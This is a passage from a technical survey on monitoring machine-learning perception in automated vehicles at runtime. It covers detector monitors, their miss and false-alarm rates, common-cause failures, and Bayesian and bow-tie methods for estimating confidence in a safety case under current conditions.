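Ten p-values of 0.5 give an *M* of about 0.2, while ten of 0.05 give about 2,100. A run of mildly unusual images can therefore trigger an alarm even if no single image would. But consecutive camera images resemble each other, so several more unusual images usually follow the first. Koutsoukos accepts that p-values from a video may not be independent and treats independence as an approximation for short windows.

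One example is a simulated emergency braking system that estimates the distance to a stopped car. Its training images contain rain from 0 to 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100, so heavier rain is unfamiliar. Rain affects the whole image, but a distant pedestrian covers only a few pixels and adds little to the reconstruction error. Koutsoukos proposes giving more weight to the pixels that most influence the network's output. This makes the monitor more relevant to the driving task, but it may still miss a pedestrian the network overlooked, because that pedestrian may not have influenced the output at all.

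### SafeML and statistical distance

Aslansefat and colleagues introduced SafeML, which compares the distribution of incoming data with that of the training data. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies SafeML to a traffic-sign recogniser in a simulated convoy. The paper measures the difference with the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average amount by which the values in one set have to move to match the other. For example, if three training pixels have brightness values of 100, 120 and 140 and three new ones have 40, 60 and 80, each value must move by 60, so the distance is 60.

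To judge whether a distance is unusually large, the method draws many random samples and calculates the share that lie at least as far from the training data. This share is the p-value, calculated separately for the red, green and blue channels. The published formula flags the image if any of the three p-values is 0.01 or lower, although one sentence of the description requires all three channels to deviate. If each test wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images, the "any" rule wrongly flags between 1% and 3%, depending on how often the channels deviate together, and the "all" rule wrongly flags at most 1%.

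A comparison of colour values detects darkness or a colour cast well, but it does not measure where the colours are in the image. Scrambling an image's pixels would leave its colour distribution unchanged, even though no detector could then find a pedestrian in it. Developers can instead compare the network's internal features, which contain more information about shapes.

SafeML can also compare a batch of recent images with the training data, which makes gradual changes easier to detect. But collecting a batch of 100 images takes ten seconds at ten images a second. SMIRK, the pedestrian emergency brake from the first section, starts its camera check less than four seconds before a possible collision, so a monitor this slow could not check an individual detection in time. It could still show that conditions have become unfamiliar.

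### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

SafeML and the autoencoder test whether an input is unusual. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) points out that unusual inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous. A detector trained in summer may recognise people in winter coats but miss a partly hidden pedestrian on a clear day, when the image as a whole looks ordinary.

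*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on aircraft landing, makes the same distinction, which applies equally to cars. It calls data *out of distribution* if they differ from the training data, and *out of model scope* if the particular model does not handle them acceptably. Retraining a detector can change which images it gets wrong, so a monitor's old error rates may no longer apply even if the monitor and the road have stayed the same.

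SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images rejected thousands of correct detections of real people, so an unfamiliar image does not necessarily mean that the detection is wrong. An emergency braking system is safer when it treats an unfamiliar detection as a reason for caution than when it rejects it.

Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging monitors by how many wrong outputs they catch, in tests that cover every likely cause of error. These causes include faulty sensors, bad weather, objects of a type the network never learned, and familiar objects in unfamiliar forms, such as an overturned truck. A monitor that reliably detects a faulty sensor may still miss an error caused by the overturned truck.

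### Checks against other sensors and over time

A car with both radar and a camera can compare them. If the radar reports an object 30 metres ahead and the camera detector reports nothing, at least one of them may be wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. It also doesn't reveal an error if both sensors miss the same person. The radar may have picked up a metal sign, and a car that braked for every such echo would be unusable. Ferreira and colleagues describe a similar problem with lasers, which can detect an obstacle but cannot provide enough information to tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle.

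A monitor can catch some perception errors by checking detections over time, because people do not vanish from one frame to the next. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, wrote such a check as a formal rule: any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead must keep a score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They tested it with a camera detector in a driving simulator. In one run, low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds and the detector missed a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor raised an alarm because a pedestrian it had been tracking disappeared from the detections without leaving the area.

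If the pedestrian had first stepped into view during the glare, the check would have had no earlier detection to compare with. A check over time can catch a detection that flickers or disappears, but not a person the detector never finds.

The detector failed in 31 of 100 difficult runs, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs. The result follows partly from how Yang and Wang defined a failure, as a violation of the same rule that the monitor checks. They also give no false-alarm figure for the 69 difficult runs in which the detector did not fail, although false alarms would be most likely in fog and glare.

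In both missed cases, the detector had labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled "statue". The simulator can check this rule because it has a record of which objects are pedestrians, but a car on the road would need another source for that information.

### Uncertainty wrappers

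An *uncertainty wrapper* is a layer of software around a black-box model that estimates how likely the model is to be wrong in the present conditions. Kläs and colleagues mention wrappers as one source of runtime evidence for a safety case. Developers usually build one as follows:

1. Choose conditions that affect the model and that the car can measure, such as rain, light and speed.
2. Run the model on labelled data and use a decision tree to divide the data into groups with similar failure rates.
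3. On separate data, count the failures in each group and calculate an upper limit on its failure rate.
4. While driving, measure the conditions, find the matching group and report its limit with each output.

Given the situation counts from *CUBICS*, a simple wrapper would report with 95% statistical confidence that the share of people missed is at most about 36% on clear days, 46% on rainy nights and 91% in fog at dawn or dusk. The limit for fog is well above the measured 77% because the count covers so few people. A full wrapper also accounts for the chance that the car is outside the conditions its developers tested.

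A safety case can trace each reported figure to a count of test results, and the wrapper needs no access to the model's internals. But, as in *CUBICS*, everyone in a group receives the same figure, regardless of clothing or distance from the car. If a rain sensor fails and the software selects the "clear" group, the figure will be too low.

Averages that are correct for each group may also do little to help identify the images in which the detector fails. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) trained several monitors to predict missed objects from weather, road type, time of day and simple image measurements such as contrast. On BDD100K, the public driving dataset that *CUBICS* also used, two of the monitors were no better than raising alarms at random.

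Salvi and colleagues' own monitor learned rules that people can read and raised few false alarms, but it caught only about 4% of the images with a missed object and none of the dangerous cases, in which the detector missed a stopped car ahead. In the abstract, Salvi and colleagues nevertheless claim that it increased safety more than other monitors did. They argue that little improvement was possible because they had already excluded the conditions in which the detector did badly. The test contained only about ten dangerous misses, so it gives little evidence of how the monitors would compare on a larger set.

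### Error rates on driving data

The table gives results from recent tests. The rows are not directly comparable, since each test defines an error differently.

| Monitor | Error to be caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yatbaz and colleagues, less sensitive setting | Lidar frame with a missed object ahead | 50% | 24% of good frames |
| The same monitor, more sensitive setting | The same | 5% | 76% of good frames |
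| Xiong and colleagues, less sensitive setting | Planned path within 1 m of a road user | 46–66% of episodes | One every 2 minutes |
| The same monitor, more sensitive setting | The same | 16–29% of episodes | One every 30 seconds |
| Salvi and colleagues, readable rules | Missed stopped car ahead | All | 3% of images |
| Salvi and colleagues, neural network | The same | 15% | 77% of images |
| Yang and Wang, simulation only | Run that violates the detection rule | 6% | None in 100 ordinary runs |

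On recorded real driving, every monitor in the table either missed many errors or raised false alarms far too often for a car to brake at each one. Xiong and colleagues note that a practical rate might be one false alarm an hour, but their test covered only 50 minutes of driving, too little to measure that rate. They do not claim that their monitor is ready for use. In simulated near-crash scenes, braking whenever their monitor raised an alarm cut UniAD's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. All of these scenes were dangerous, so the experiment does not show how often the car would brake unnecessarily in normal traffic.

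Yang and Wang's favorable simulation result also comes from too few runs to estimate the monitor's error rates precisely. With 100 ordinary runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% per run. With 31 failures, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 21%.

*LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) compares four monitors for camera detectors on two driving datasets. The monitors missed between 3% and 46% of the images in which the detector had overlooked something. The paper gives no false-alarm rates, and a monitor can reach a very low miss rate by raising an alarm on almost every image. In one comparison, the new monitor was best at ranking images by risk but missed 21% of the images with detector errors at its chosen threshold, while a simpler monitor missed 6%. A safety case therefore needs both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at the threshold the car will use.

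Missing labels can also distort these rates. Keser and Knoll show apparent false alarms on images with incomplete labels. In one image, the detector had found distant vehicles that nobody had labelled.

### What an alarm or a silent monitor shows

Even a monitor much better than those in the table can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose the detector fails in one frame in 1,000, and the monitor catches 90% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of good frames. In a million frames, the results would be:

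| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector fails | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Detector works | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms, or about 8%, are real. Most of the alarms are false because good frames far outnumber bad ones. Catching 99% of failures would raise the share of real alarms only to about 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share to 47%.

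A silent monitor is reassuring, but the chance of failure does not fall to zero. Of the 989,110 frames without an alarm, 100 contain a failure, or about 1 in 10,000. In general, if *π* is the detector's failure rate, *s* the share of failures the monitor catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, then:

P(failure if there is no alarm) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Now the car drives into fog, where the monitor catches only 50% of failures. If the other rates stay the same, 500 failures per million frames pass without an alarm, so the chance of failure when the monitor is silent rises fivefold, to about 1 in 2,000. But the software still uses the 90% detection rate from the original test, so it continues to report 1 in 10,000, and the confidence in the safety case does not change.

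Fog will probably make the detector worse as well. If the detector fails in one foggy frame in 100, the chance that it fails without an alarm rises to about 1 in 200, about 50 times the reported figure. To avoid this mistake, developers would have to measure both the detector's and the monitor's error rates in fog.

The same calculation works for the real monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues tested. The detector missed an object in 15% of their test frames. At the monitor's less sensitive setting, the chance of a miss rises to 27% when there is an alarm and falls to 11% when there isn't. These changes are modest, so a safety case that treated either an alarm or its absence as conclusive would be wrong.

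### When one cause disables both

A monitor adds little protection against *common-cause failures*, in which whatever makes the detector fail also makes the monitor fail. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of detector failures in tests with a clean camera, but on the road one failure in ten comes from a blocked lens, which also prevents the monitor from raising an alarm. The monitor then catches 90% of the remaining nine-tenths, or 81% of all failures. Even if it caught every other failure, it would still miss the one in ten caused by a blocked lens.

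A check for unfamiliar inputs should flag a completely black image. A camera that freezes and keeps sending its last picture of an empty road is harder to detect, because the picture looks familiar, the networks in an ensemble agree about it, and nothing disappears from one frame to the next. To find the fault, the monitor needs information from outside the image, such as wheel speed showing that the car is moving while the picture stays still.

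Partial blockage can also leave most of an image looking normal. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu study dirt or an insect on the lens of a camera that guides a taxiing aircraft. Their monitor can use data from outside the neural network, including redundant sensors and the pilot's input. A driverless car can also use redundant sensors, but it has no driver to provide input as the pilot does.

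A monitor can share the detector's weaknesses even when the camera works perfectly. Xiong and colleagues found that between 11% and 21% of the planned near-collisions involved a road user the planner had not detected. Their simpler monitor reads only the planner's internal signals. With the threshold set so that 10% of safe plans caused an alarm, it caught a smaller share of these near-collisions on all four planners than of those with a detected road user. Depending on the planner's perception therefore weakened the monitor, but it still caught some near-collisions with undetected road users.

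Errors in labels shared by the detector and its monitor are harder to notice. If the people who labelled the training data overlooked dim figures at the roadside, the monitor is trained to treat the detector's failure to report them as correct, and test data with the same gaps will not reveal the mistake.

Monitoring the detector with a separate sensor removes some of the causes that could make both fail, but not all. Lidar does not depend on the camera's lens, but heavy fog can weaken both sensors. They may also share a power supply, a computer or a clock. If a safety case includes the claim that a monitor catches 90% of failures, it therefore has to list the causes of failure that the monitor shares with the detector. The test has to include these causes, by covering the lens, freezing the picture or cutting the power.

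## Estimating confidence for the conditions of the moment

A car with a good safety record can still drive into fog where its pedestrian detector works badly. The safety case may support a claim about the whole operational design domain (ODD), but what matters in the fog is how far that claim holds on this stretch of road, given what the car senses now.

### Momentary and accumulated confidence

*Accumulated confidence* in a vehicle type comes from all its tests and journeys, and it changes slowly as evidence arrives. *Momentary confidence* is based on the same evidence but is specific to present conditions. It can fall within seconds when the vehicle enters fog, and it should recover when the fog clears.

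Suppose 1% of encounters with pedestrians happen in fog, and the car fails to brake in time in one foggy encounter in 100 and one clear encounter in 10,000. Over all encounters:

P(failure) = 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0002

The average probability of failure per encounter is about 1 in 5,000. If the sensors establish that there is fog, the probability of failure in the next encounter is 1 in 100, about 50 times the average. If they indicate only an 80% probability of fog, it is about 1 in 125.

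Live readings change how much weight fog gets in this calculation, while tests and road records change the estimated failure rate in fog. Crossing one foggy valley without an accident provides almost no evidence about that rate, so the car's momentary confidence should recover because the fog has cleared, not because the car got through it. If a whole fleet's records show that the failure rate in fog is 1 in 20, the new estimate should stay in place after the weather clears.

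The claim also needs to be reworded as "the detector misses at most 7% of people in conditions like the present ones". There is usually less evidence for this narrower claim. The *CUBICS* test, for example, included only 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk.

### Confidence in the evidence under present conditions

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, calculate confidence in an automated valet parking system's object detector under current conditions. The driver leaves the car at a drop-off zone, and the car drives itself to a free space, braking if the detector reports an obstacle too close. The safety argument comes from *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024), which addressed the need for a new safety case each time developers update the detector.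 Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance add confidence figures that change with the weather while the detector stays the same.

Their method has six steps:

1. Draw an *ability graph*, which shows what the car must be able to do and what each ability depends on. Detecting an obstacle depends on weather, sun angle and illumination, among other things.
2. Analyse the hazard, here a failure to detect an object. List the events that lead to it and follow from it, and the conditions that affect each event. Fog affects detection, for example, and a wet surface affects braking.
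3. Build a *fault tree*, which breaks the hazard down into causes. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that one is enough.
4. Give each condition measurable limits. Heavy rain means at least 0.77 cm an hour, and the worst class of fog means visibility below 60 metres.
5. Turn the fault tree into a Bayesian network, with a node for each event and a probability table for each gate.
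6. While the car drives, enter the current readings of light, rain, speed and other conditions, and calculate the probabilities that follow from them.

This gives separate confidence figures for the data, the model and the testing. The data network accounts for whether the dataset covers the relevant scenarios. The model network adds the spread of the detector's outputs under dropout sampling, and the testing network adds a comparison of test outputs with ground truth.

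Suppose, for illustration, that experts judge the training data adequate with probability 0.95 in dry weather and 0.60 in rain, and that it rains 10% of the time. Confidence in the data is 0.915 when the weather is unknown and falls to 0.60 once the sensor reports rain. The reading determines which of the experts' probabilities applies, but it provides no evidence that 0.60 is the right figure for rain. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance state that domain experts typically set the initial probability tables, which can later be refined using simulation or operating data.

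One table uses a measured ratio, the number of times relevant scenarios appear in the dataset divided by the number of samples. This is a weak measure of coverage because 10,000 nearly identical pictures of one relevant scenario would score 100%. The method also reports variance as a measure of uncertainty, but the variance of a node with only two states, such as adequate and inadequate, is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one state. A confidence of 0.60 therefore has a variance of 0.24 whether it comes from a guess or from thousands of tests.

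The limits in step 4 can also come from data. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used decision trees to refine them from simulation runs. Engineers should review the refined limits, as the published rules show. In very heavy rain at 60 km/h, with light and sun angle in certain ranges, one rule places the car inside the ODD when visibility is below about 2.6 km, while another places it outside when visibility is better.

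The demonstration ran in CARLA, a driving simulator, where a script changed the weather and the Bayesian network produced confidence values as the car drove. It did not include a comparison of these values with the detector's errors. A basic check would be whether the detector misses more people when confidence is lower. Even that would not show that a confidence of 0.60 that the data are adequate for rain is correct, because the data are either adequate or not, so there is no frequency to compare with 0.60. Engineers could get a figure they can check by replacing the expert's judgement with a count, such as the 218 of 375 people that the *CUBICS* detector found on rainy nights, but that would estimate the detector's reliability, not confidence in the data.

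### Whether a proof still applies

Some safety arguments rest on a mathematical proof that a controller keeps the vehicle safe if certain assumptions hold. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) estimate during operation whether such a proof still applies. They write the assumptions as a logical formula that, if true, guarantees safety. They then build a monitor for each assumption and combine the monitors' outputs according to the formula. For example, if the monitors give two independent assumptions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the combined probability is their product, 0.72, when both must hold, and 0.98 when one is enough, as with redundant sensors.

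They tested the method on two simulated vehicles with neural-network controllers. The first is the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car's engine is too weak to drive straight up a hill, so the car must first gain speed by driving up the opposite slope. The car counts as safe if it reaches the top within 110 steps. The proof assumes that the car's starting position and sensor noise lie within a verified range, and that the car moves as the model predicts for the less steep of two possible hills.

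The second vehicle follows an underwater pipeline and must stay between 10 and 50 metres from it for the next 30 seconds. In about a third of the runs, a fin sticks and limits how sharply the vehicle can turn, which violates the assumption about its motion.

Ruchkin and colleagues calibrated each monitor separately on half of the data, then tested the combinations on the other half. The table shows how well each predicted safety. "Average error" is the expected calibration error from the earlier section. "Worst overconfidence" is the largest amount by which the stated confidence exceeded the observed frequency of safety in any of ten confidence ranges. A negative value means the average result was not overconfident in any range.

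| Monitor | Mountain car, average error | Mountain car, worst overconfidence | Underwater, average error | Underwater, worst overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assumption only | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.111 | 0.316 |
| Second assumption only | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.239 | 0.317 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.107 | 0.184 |
| Product squared | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.239 | −0.044 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.467 | 0.188 | 0.417 |
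| Logistic regression | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.079 | 0.143 |
| Sequential Bayes | 0.328 | 0.572 | 0.140 | 0.220 |

On the mountain car, the product halved the average error and cut the worst overconfidence by more than half. On the underwater vehicle, its average error was almost the same as the better single monitor's. Sequential Bayes was worse calibrated on the mountain car than either monitor alone, so the abstract's claim that combined monitors are better calibrated than their parts depends on the method of combination. Logistic regression did best overall, but it needs data that record both monitors and both assumptions together. The product doesn't need such joint data, so separate teams could develop the monitors.

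An overconfidence of 0.18 is still large for a safety case. Ruchkin and colleagues tried to reduce it by penalising overconfidence more heavily during calibration. For the underwater vehicle, the product's worst overconfidence fell from 0.184 to −0.08, but its average error rose from 0.107 to 0.31 because it now understated safety. For the mountain car, the overconfidence hardly changed. One of its monitors became more conservative on average but less conservative when its confidence was 90% or higher, which is when a false reading is most likely to keep a vehicle moving.

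The theory has a similar limitation. A product can never exceed either of its factors, so if the combined reading is *x*, each monitor's reading is at least *x*. If each monitor's calibration error is at most *e*, and the independence conditions hold, then:

P(both assumptions hold) ≥ (x − e)²

This bound applies when *x* is at least *e*. Even with perfect monitors, a reading of 0.5 guarantees a probability of only 0.25. With monitor errors of up to 0.05, a reading of 0.95 guarantees 0.81. Ruchkin and colleagues prove their bounds for only two assumptions, and a road vehicle would need many more.

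They describe independence as a conservative simplification unless the assumptions share a cause of failure. A shared cause matters only when one assumption is enough on its own, as with the two pedestrian detectors that share a camera.

The method predicts safety well only if broken assumptions usually lead to danger. They did in these tests. When the assumptions failed, the mountain car was still safe 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle 6% of the time. A car on the road can leave its verified conditions and usually still arrive safely, so low confidence in the proof would be a poor estimate of the risk.

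The larger obstacle to using it on the road is perception. Both controllers received a few numbers, such as position, speed or heading, rather than camera images. A proof for a camera-based emergency brake would have to assume something like "the detector reports every person in the car's path in time". That assumption would then need a calibrated monitor, and the monitors in the previous section either missed many such errors or raised too many false alarms.

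### The probability of correct behaviour

Another option is to estimate directly whether the vehicle is doing what it should. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, call this estimate an *assurance measure* and define it as the probability that a system has a stated property. Their example is an unmanned aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the nose wheel's distance from the centreline and the aircraft's deviation in heading, and a conventional controller then steers. The property is that the aircraft stays within two metres of the centreline.

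A *dynamic Bayesian network*, which repeats the same nodes at each time step and links each step to the next, estimates where the aircraft is across the width of the runway. It divides the width into nine intervals and calculates the probability that the aircraft is in each one. The Bayesian network's inputs are the neural network's two estimates, the image and a check for unfamiliar images. The assurance measure is the sum of the probabilities for the seven intervals within two metres of the centreline. The Bayesian network also forecasts the probabilities up to six steps ahead, about two seconds, and the forecasts become less certain with each step.

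The claim counts as false if the probability of being outside the two-metre limit is at least 30%. Asaadi and colleagues chose this threshold with their industrial partners to balance the danger of leaving the runway against the downside of stopping too often. The table compares decisions made this way in a flight simulator with decisions based only on the neural network's position estimate. The first three rows use one version of the neural network and the last two use another.

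| Conditions | Violations caught, estimate alone | Good positions accepted, estimate alone | Violations caught, assurance measure | Good positions accepted, assurance measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 7:30 am | 95% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear, 10:15 am | 87% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Overcast, 7:30 am | 85% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Overcast, 12:15 pm | 1% | 100% | 99% | 80% |
| Clear, 11:45 am | 20% | 100% | 80% | 98% |

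In overcast conditions at 12:15 pm, the assurance measure almost always detected that the aircraft had strayed, whereas the neural network's own estimate almost never did. Asaadi and colleagues are "cautiously optimistic" about the results and say that the validation is not exhaustive. The perfect scores are hard to interpret without knowing how many violations they are based on.

The assurance measure contains a second learned perception component, which could also explain the improvement. It interprets the images with 280 decision trees trained on pictures with known aircraft positions. This explanation is less reassuring because both components depend on the same camera, so a dirty lens could mislead both.

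These results show how good the decisions are at one threshold, but not whether a stated 95% is right 95% of the time. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, ran this kind of check on the neural network alone. They used a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the neural network's error on an image from its errors on similar images and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. In familiar conditions, 68% of the actual errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, as they should, but only 91% fell within two, where about 95% should, so errors outside the wider range were nearly twice as common as expected. In fog and at 6 pm, which were new to the model, its uncertainty rose noticeably, a sign that neither the model nor the neural network could be trusted there.

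That check covers only the component, while the two-metre property concerns the whole aircraft. Even with a perfectly accurate position estimate, the aircraft could stray from the centreline if the controller steered badly. The approach should transfer fairly well to lane keeping in cars, where the property also depends on one measurable distance. It is harder to apply to emergency braking, where the property depends on people the car may not have detected.

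### Collision rates from a bow-tie diagram

None of these probabilities accounts for how often danger arises. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) includes this frequency by estimating the expected number of collisions per minute. It starts from a *bow-tie diagram*, which has threats on the left, loss of control in the middle and harm on the right. Barriers on each side can stop one event from leading to the next.

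For a simulated car, the threats are pedestrians crossing the road and other vehicles in its path. The first barrier is the learned navigation component, which should slow down for them. If it fails, the car approaches the obstacle at an unsafe speed, which is the event in the middle. The second barrier is a radar-based emergency brake, and if that fails too, the car collides. With *T* for the frequency of each threat and *B* for the probability that a barrier works:

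unsafe approaches per minute = T₁(1 − B₁) + T₂(1 − B₂)

collisions per minute = unsafe approaches per minute × (1 − B₃)

Suppose the car meets one pedestrian and two vehicles a minute, navigation handles 90% of them, and the emergency brake works 80% of the time. The car then averages 0.3 unsafe approaches and 0.06 collisions a minute. If a blurred camera lowers navigation's success rate to 60%, the collision rate rises to 0.24 a minute. At a collision rate λ, the probability of at least one collision in time *t* is 1 − e^(−λt), so the probability of a collision in the next minute rises from 5.8% to 21.3%.

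Hartsell and colleagues estimated the barrier probabilities by simulating scenes with only one kind of threat and counting how often the barrier failed under each condition. For navigation, the conditions were blur and blockage in each of three cameras and the output of a monitor for unfamiliar images. The emergency brake's success rate fell as rain increased and dropped to zero if the radar failed. *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022), which uses the same tool, stores such probabilities in lookup tables for use during operation.

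Testing every combination of seven conditions would take too many simulations, so the researchers measured the effect of each condition separately and combined the results. Their simplified formula treats the conditions as independent, both overall and among the cases where the barrier works. These two assumptions can conflict, and the formula can then give a probability above 100%. For example, suppose a barrier works 80% of the time overall, 90% of the time when the first camera is clear, and 90% of the time when the second is clear. When both are clear, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.9 / 0.8, or about 101%.

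The equations can also underestimate the collision rate when the car's state is uncertain. They average the rate of unsafe approaches over the possible states, average the emergency brake's failure probability separately, and multiply the two. Suppose there is one threat a minute and a 10% probability of fog, and each barrier fails half the time in fog and 1% of the time in clear air. Each average is 0.059, and multiplying them gives 0.0035 collisions a minute. Calculating the collision rate in each state before averaging gives 0.025, about seven times as high, because the barriers fail together mainly in fog. Hartsell and colleagues assume that the environmental conditions are known exactly, which avoids the problem for weather as long as the readings are right.

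In 608 simulated scenes in CARLA, collisions became more frequent as the estimated rate rose, although the method tended to overestimate when it predicted more than one collision a minute. The changing estimate fitted the data better than a constant rate of 0.829 collisions a minute, the average later observed, with a log likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7. The difference is far too large to be luck, but the outcome of a typical scene was only about 5% more probable under the changing estimate than under the constant rate, and most of the variation between scenes remained.

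The method is also much easier to test on a car that crashes almost once a minute than on a roadworthy one. For a vehicle that crashes once in a million minutes, 608 one-minute scenes would probably contain no collisions. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling would rarely produce such events and propose searching for them deliberately. They also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle. The estimated probability of a collision rose to 0.25 when a thruster weakened and fell to 0.15 after the vehicle adjusted its other thrusters, but they had not yet checked these estimates over many runs.

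The risk calculation took only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supplied its inputs lengthened each processing cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 2.7 metres in the extra time.

### Probabilities of system states

Arshadizadeh and colleagues combine a check on the learned component with the state of the vehicle. In their simulated platoon, automated vehicles follow a human-driven one at close range and adjust their speed to traffic signs that a neural network reads. SafeML flags images whose colours differ from those in the training data. A Bayesian network uses the sign, the flag, the vehicle's speed, the distance between vehicles and sensor quality to estimate the probability of each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure".

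In the published results, distance and sensor quality stay the same, so the output depends only on the flag and on whether the vehicle exceeds the limit the neural network read. The table omits two milder states, "safe with uncertainty" and "warning".

| SafeML flag | Speed | Fully safe | Elevated or high risk | Critical ML failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Within the limit | 42.5% | 28.1% | 4.1% |
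| No | Above the limit | 10.2% | 56.4% | 4.0% |
| Yes | Within the limit | 2.4% | 34.3% | 54.1% |
| Yes | Above the limit | 3.0% | 40.4% | 42.5% |

The flag has the intended effect of making critical failure the most likely state even when speed and distance look normal. Without it, if the neural network misreads a sign and outputs too high a limit, the vehicle appears to comply and "fully safe" remains the most likely state.

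But the percentages are not credible as probabilities. With no flag, a legal speed and a safe distance, the calculated probability that the vehicle is at elevated or high risk is still 28%. If the flag is already raised, speeding increases the calculated probability that the vehicle is fully safe from 2.4% to 3.0% and reduces the combined probability of the three most serious states from 88% to 83%. Graydon and Holloway found similarly implausible results when they varied the inputs of confidence calculations.

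The evidence for the flag is also limited. Arshadizadeh and colleagues concentrated on signs that the neural network had misread and gave detailed SafeML results for only two of them. Two of the eight flagged cases in their results were signs that the network had read correctly. The researchers consider such false alarms acceptable because the fallback is safe, and they acknowledge that SafeML sometimes misses errors. But because they tested mostly misread signs, their results cannot show how often the vehicles would enter the fallback on an ordinary drive.

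### Why the outputs are not interchangeable

All these methods produce numbers that change with conditions, but the numbers measure different things.

| Method | Output | Observation that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance | Confidence that the data, model or tests are adequate | No direct frequency; at best, whether errors increase as confidence falls |
| Ruchkin and colleagues | Probability that the assumptions of a proof hold | How often the assumptions hold at each confidence level |
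| Asaadi and colleagues | Probability that the vehicle is within its limit | How often it is within the limit at each stated probability |
| Hartsell and colleagues | Expected collisions per minute | Collisions counted over time |
| Arshadizadeh and colleagues | Probabilities of six system states | How often each state occurs, if someone can define the states precisely enough to count them |

Confidence in a claim is easy to confuse with the probability of correct behaviour because both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose engineers have 0.90 confidence that the detector misses at most 7% of people in present conditions. The miss rate could be anything from zero to 7% if the claim is true, and anything from 7% to 100% if it is false. The probability of missing the next person could therefore be as low as 0.1 × 0.07, or 0.7%, and as high as 0.9 × 0.07 + 0.1 × 1, or 16.3%. To narrow this range, engineers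 need the distribution of the miss rate, not just the confidence that it is below a limit.

A hazard rate also depends on how often the car meets people. On a quiet country road in fog, a car might fail to brake in time in 20% of encounters but have only one encounter every 100 minutes, which gives a rate of 0.002 failures a minute. At a busy crossing in clear weather, it might fail in 1% of encounters but have two a minute, which gives a rate of 0.02. The hazard rate is ten times higher at the crossing, although the car is 20 times less likely to fail in any one encounter there. Software that used the hazard rate to measure confidence in the detector would therefore assign it more confidence in the fog than at the crossing.

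The opposite mistake would be to use only the reliability figure and treat the crossing as the safer place. Expected harm is higher at the crossing, and slowing down there may prevent more collisions than on the empty road. But the claim about the detector is still false in the fog on the empty road, and the low rate there would rise as soon as a group of walkers appeared.

Engineers also cannot enter a hazard rate into a safety argument as if it were doubt about a claim, because the probability it gives depends on the length of time considered. A rate of 0.02 collisions a minute gives a 2% probability of a collision in one minute and 70% in an hour. Engineers can use the rate to support a claim about the rate itself, such as "in present conditions, the car has fewer than 0.03 collisions a minute". Confidence in that claim depends on the amount of evidence for each barrier, which the rate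 alone does not show. Under the formula that Hartsell and colleagues use, a barrier that failed in 1 of 8 simulated scenes and one that failed in 35 of 178 both have an estimated failure probability of 0.20. The researchers leave confidence bounds that reflect uncertainty about the car's state to future work, but a safety case would also need bounds that reflect the number of scenes.

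## Updating the safety case from operating data

Operating data can show which part of a safety case currently applies, and it can also change the evidence in the case. If a fleet's detectors miss far more cones on the road than in testing, the claim about the detector needs revising.

### How the idea developed

Aviation has long measured how safely systems perform in service, but mostly outside the safety case. In their 2015 paper on dynamic safety cases, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed linking the two, so that monitoring could lead to changes in the safety argument. Herd and Heinemann report that Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) choose what to monitor by listing possible challenges to each claim in the argument, along with the counter-evidence that would support each challenge. The system should then monitor for that counter-evidence.

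In a talk titled *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) distinguish updating an assurance case during a mission from updating it between missions. They aim to confirm in operation that the approved level of safety still holds. By contrast, the traditional view they describe treats an argument that needs changing after the system has operated as invalid to begin with.

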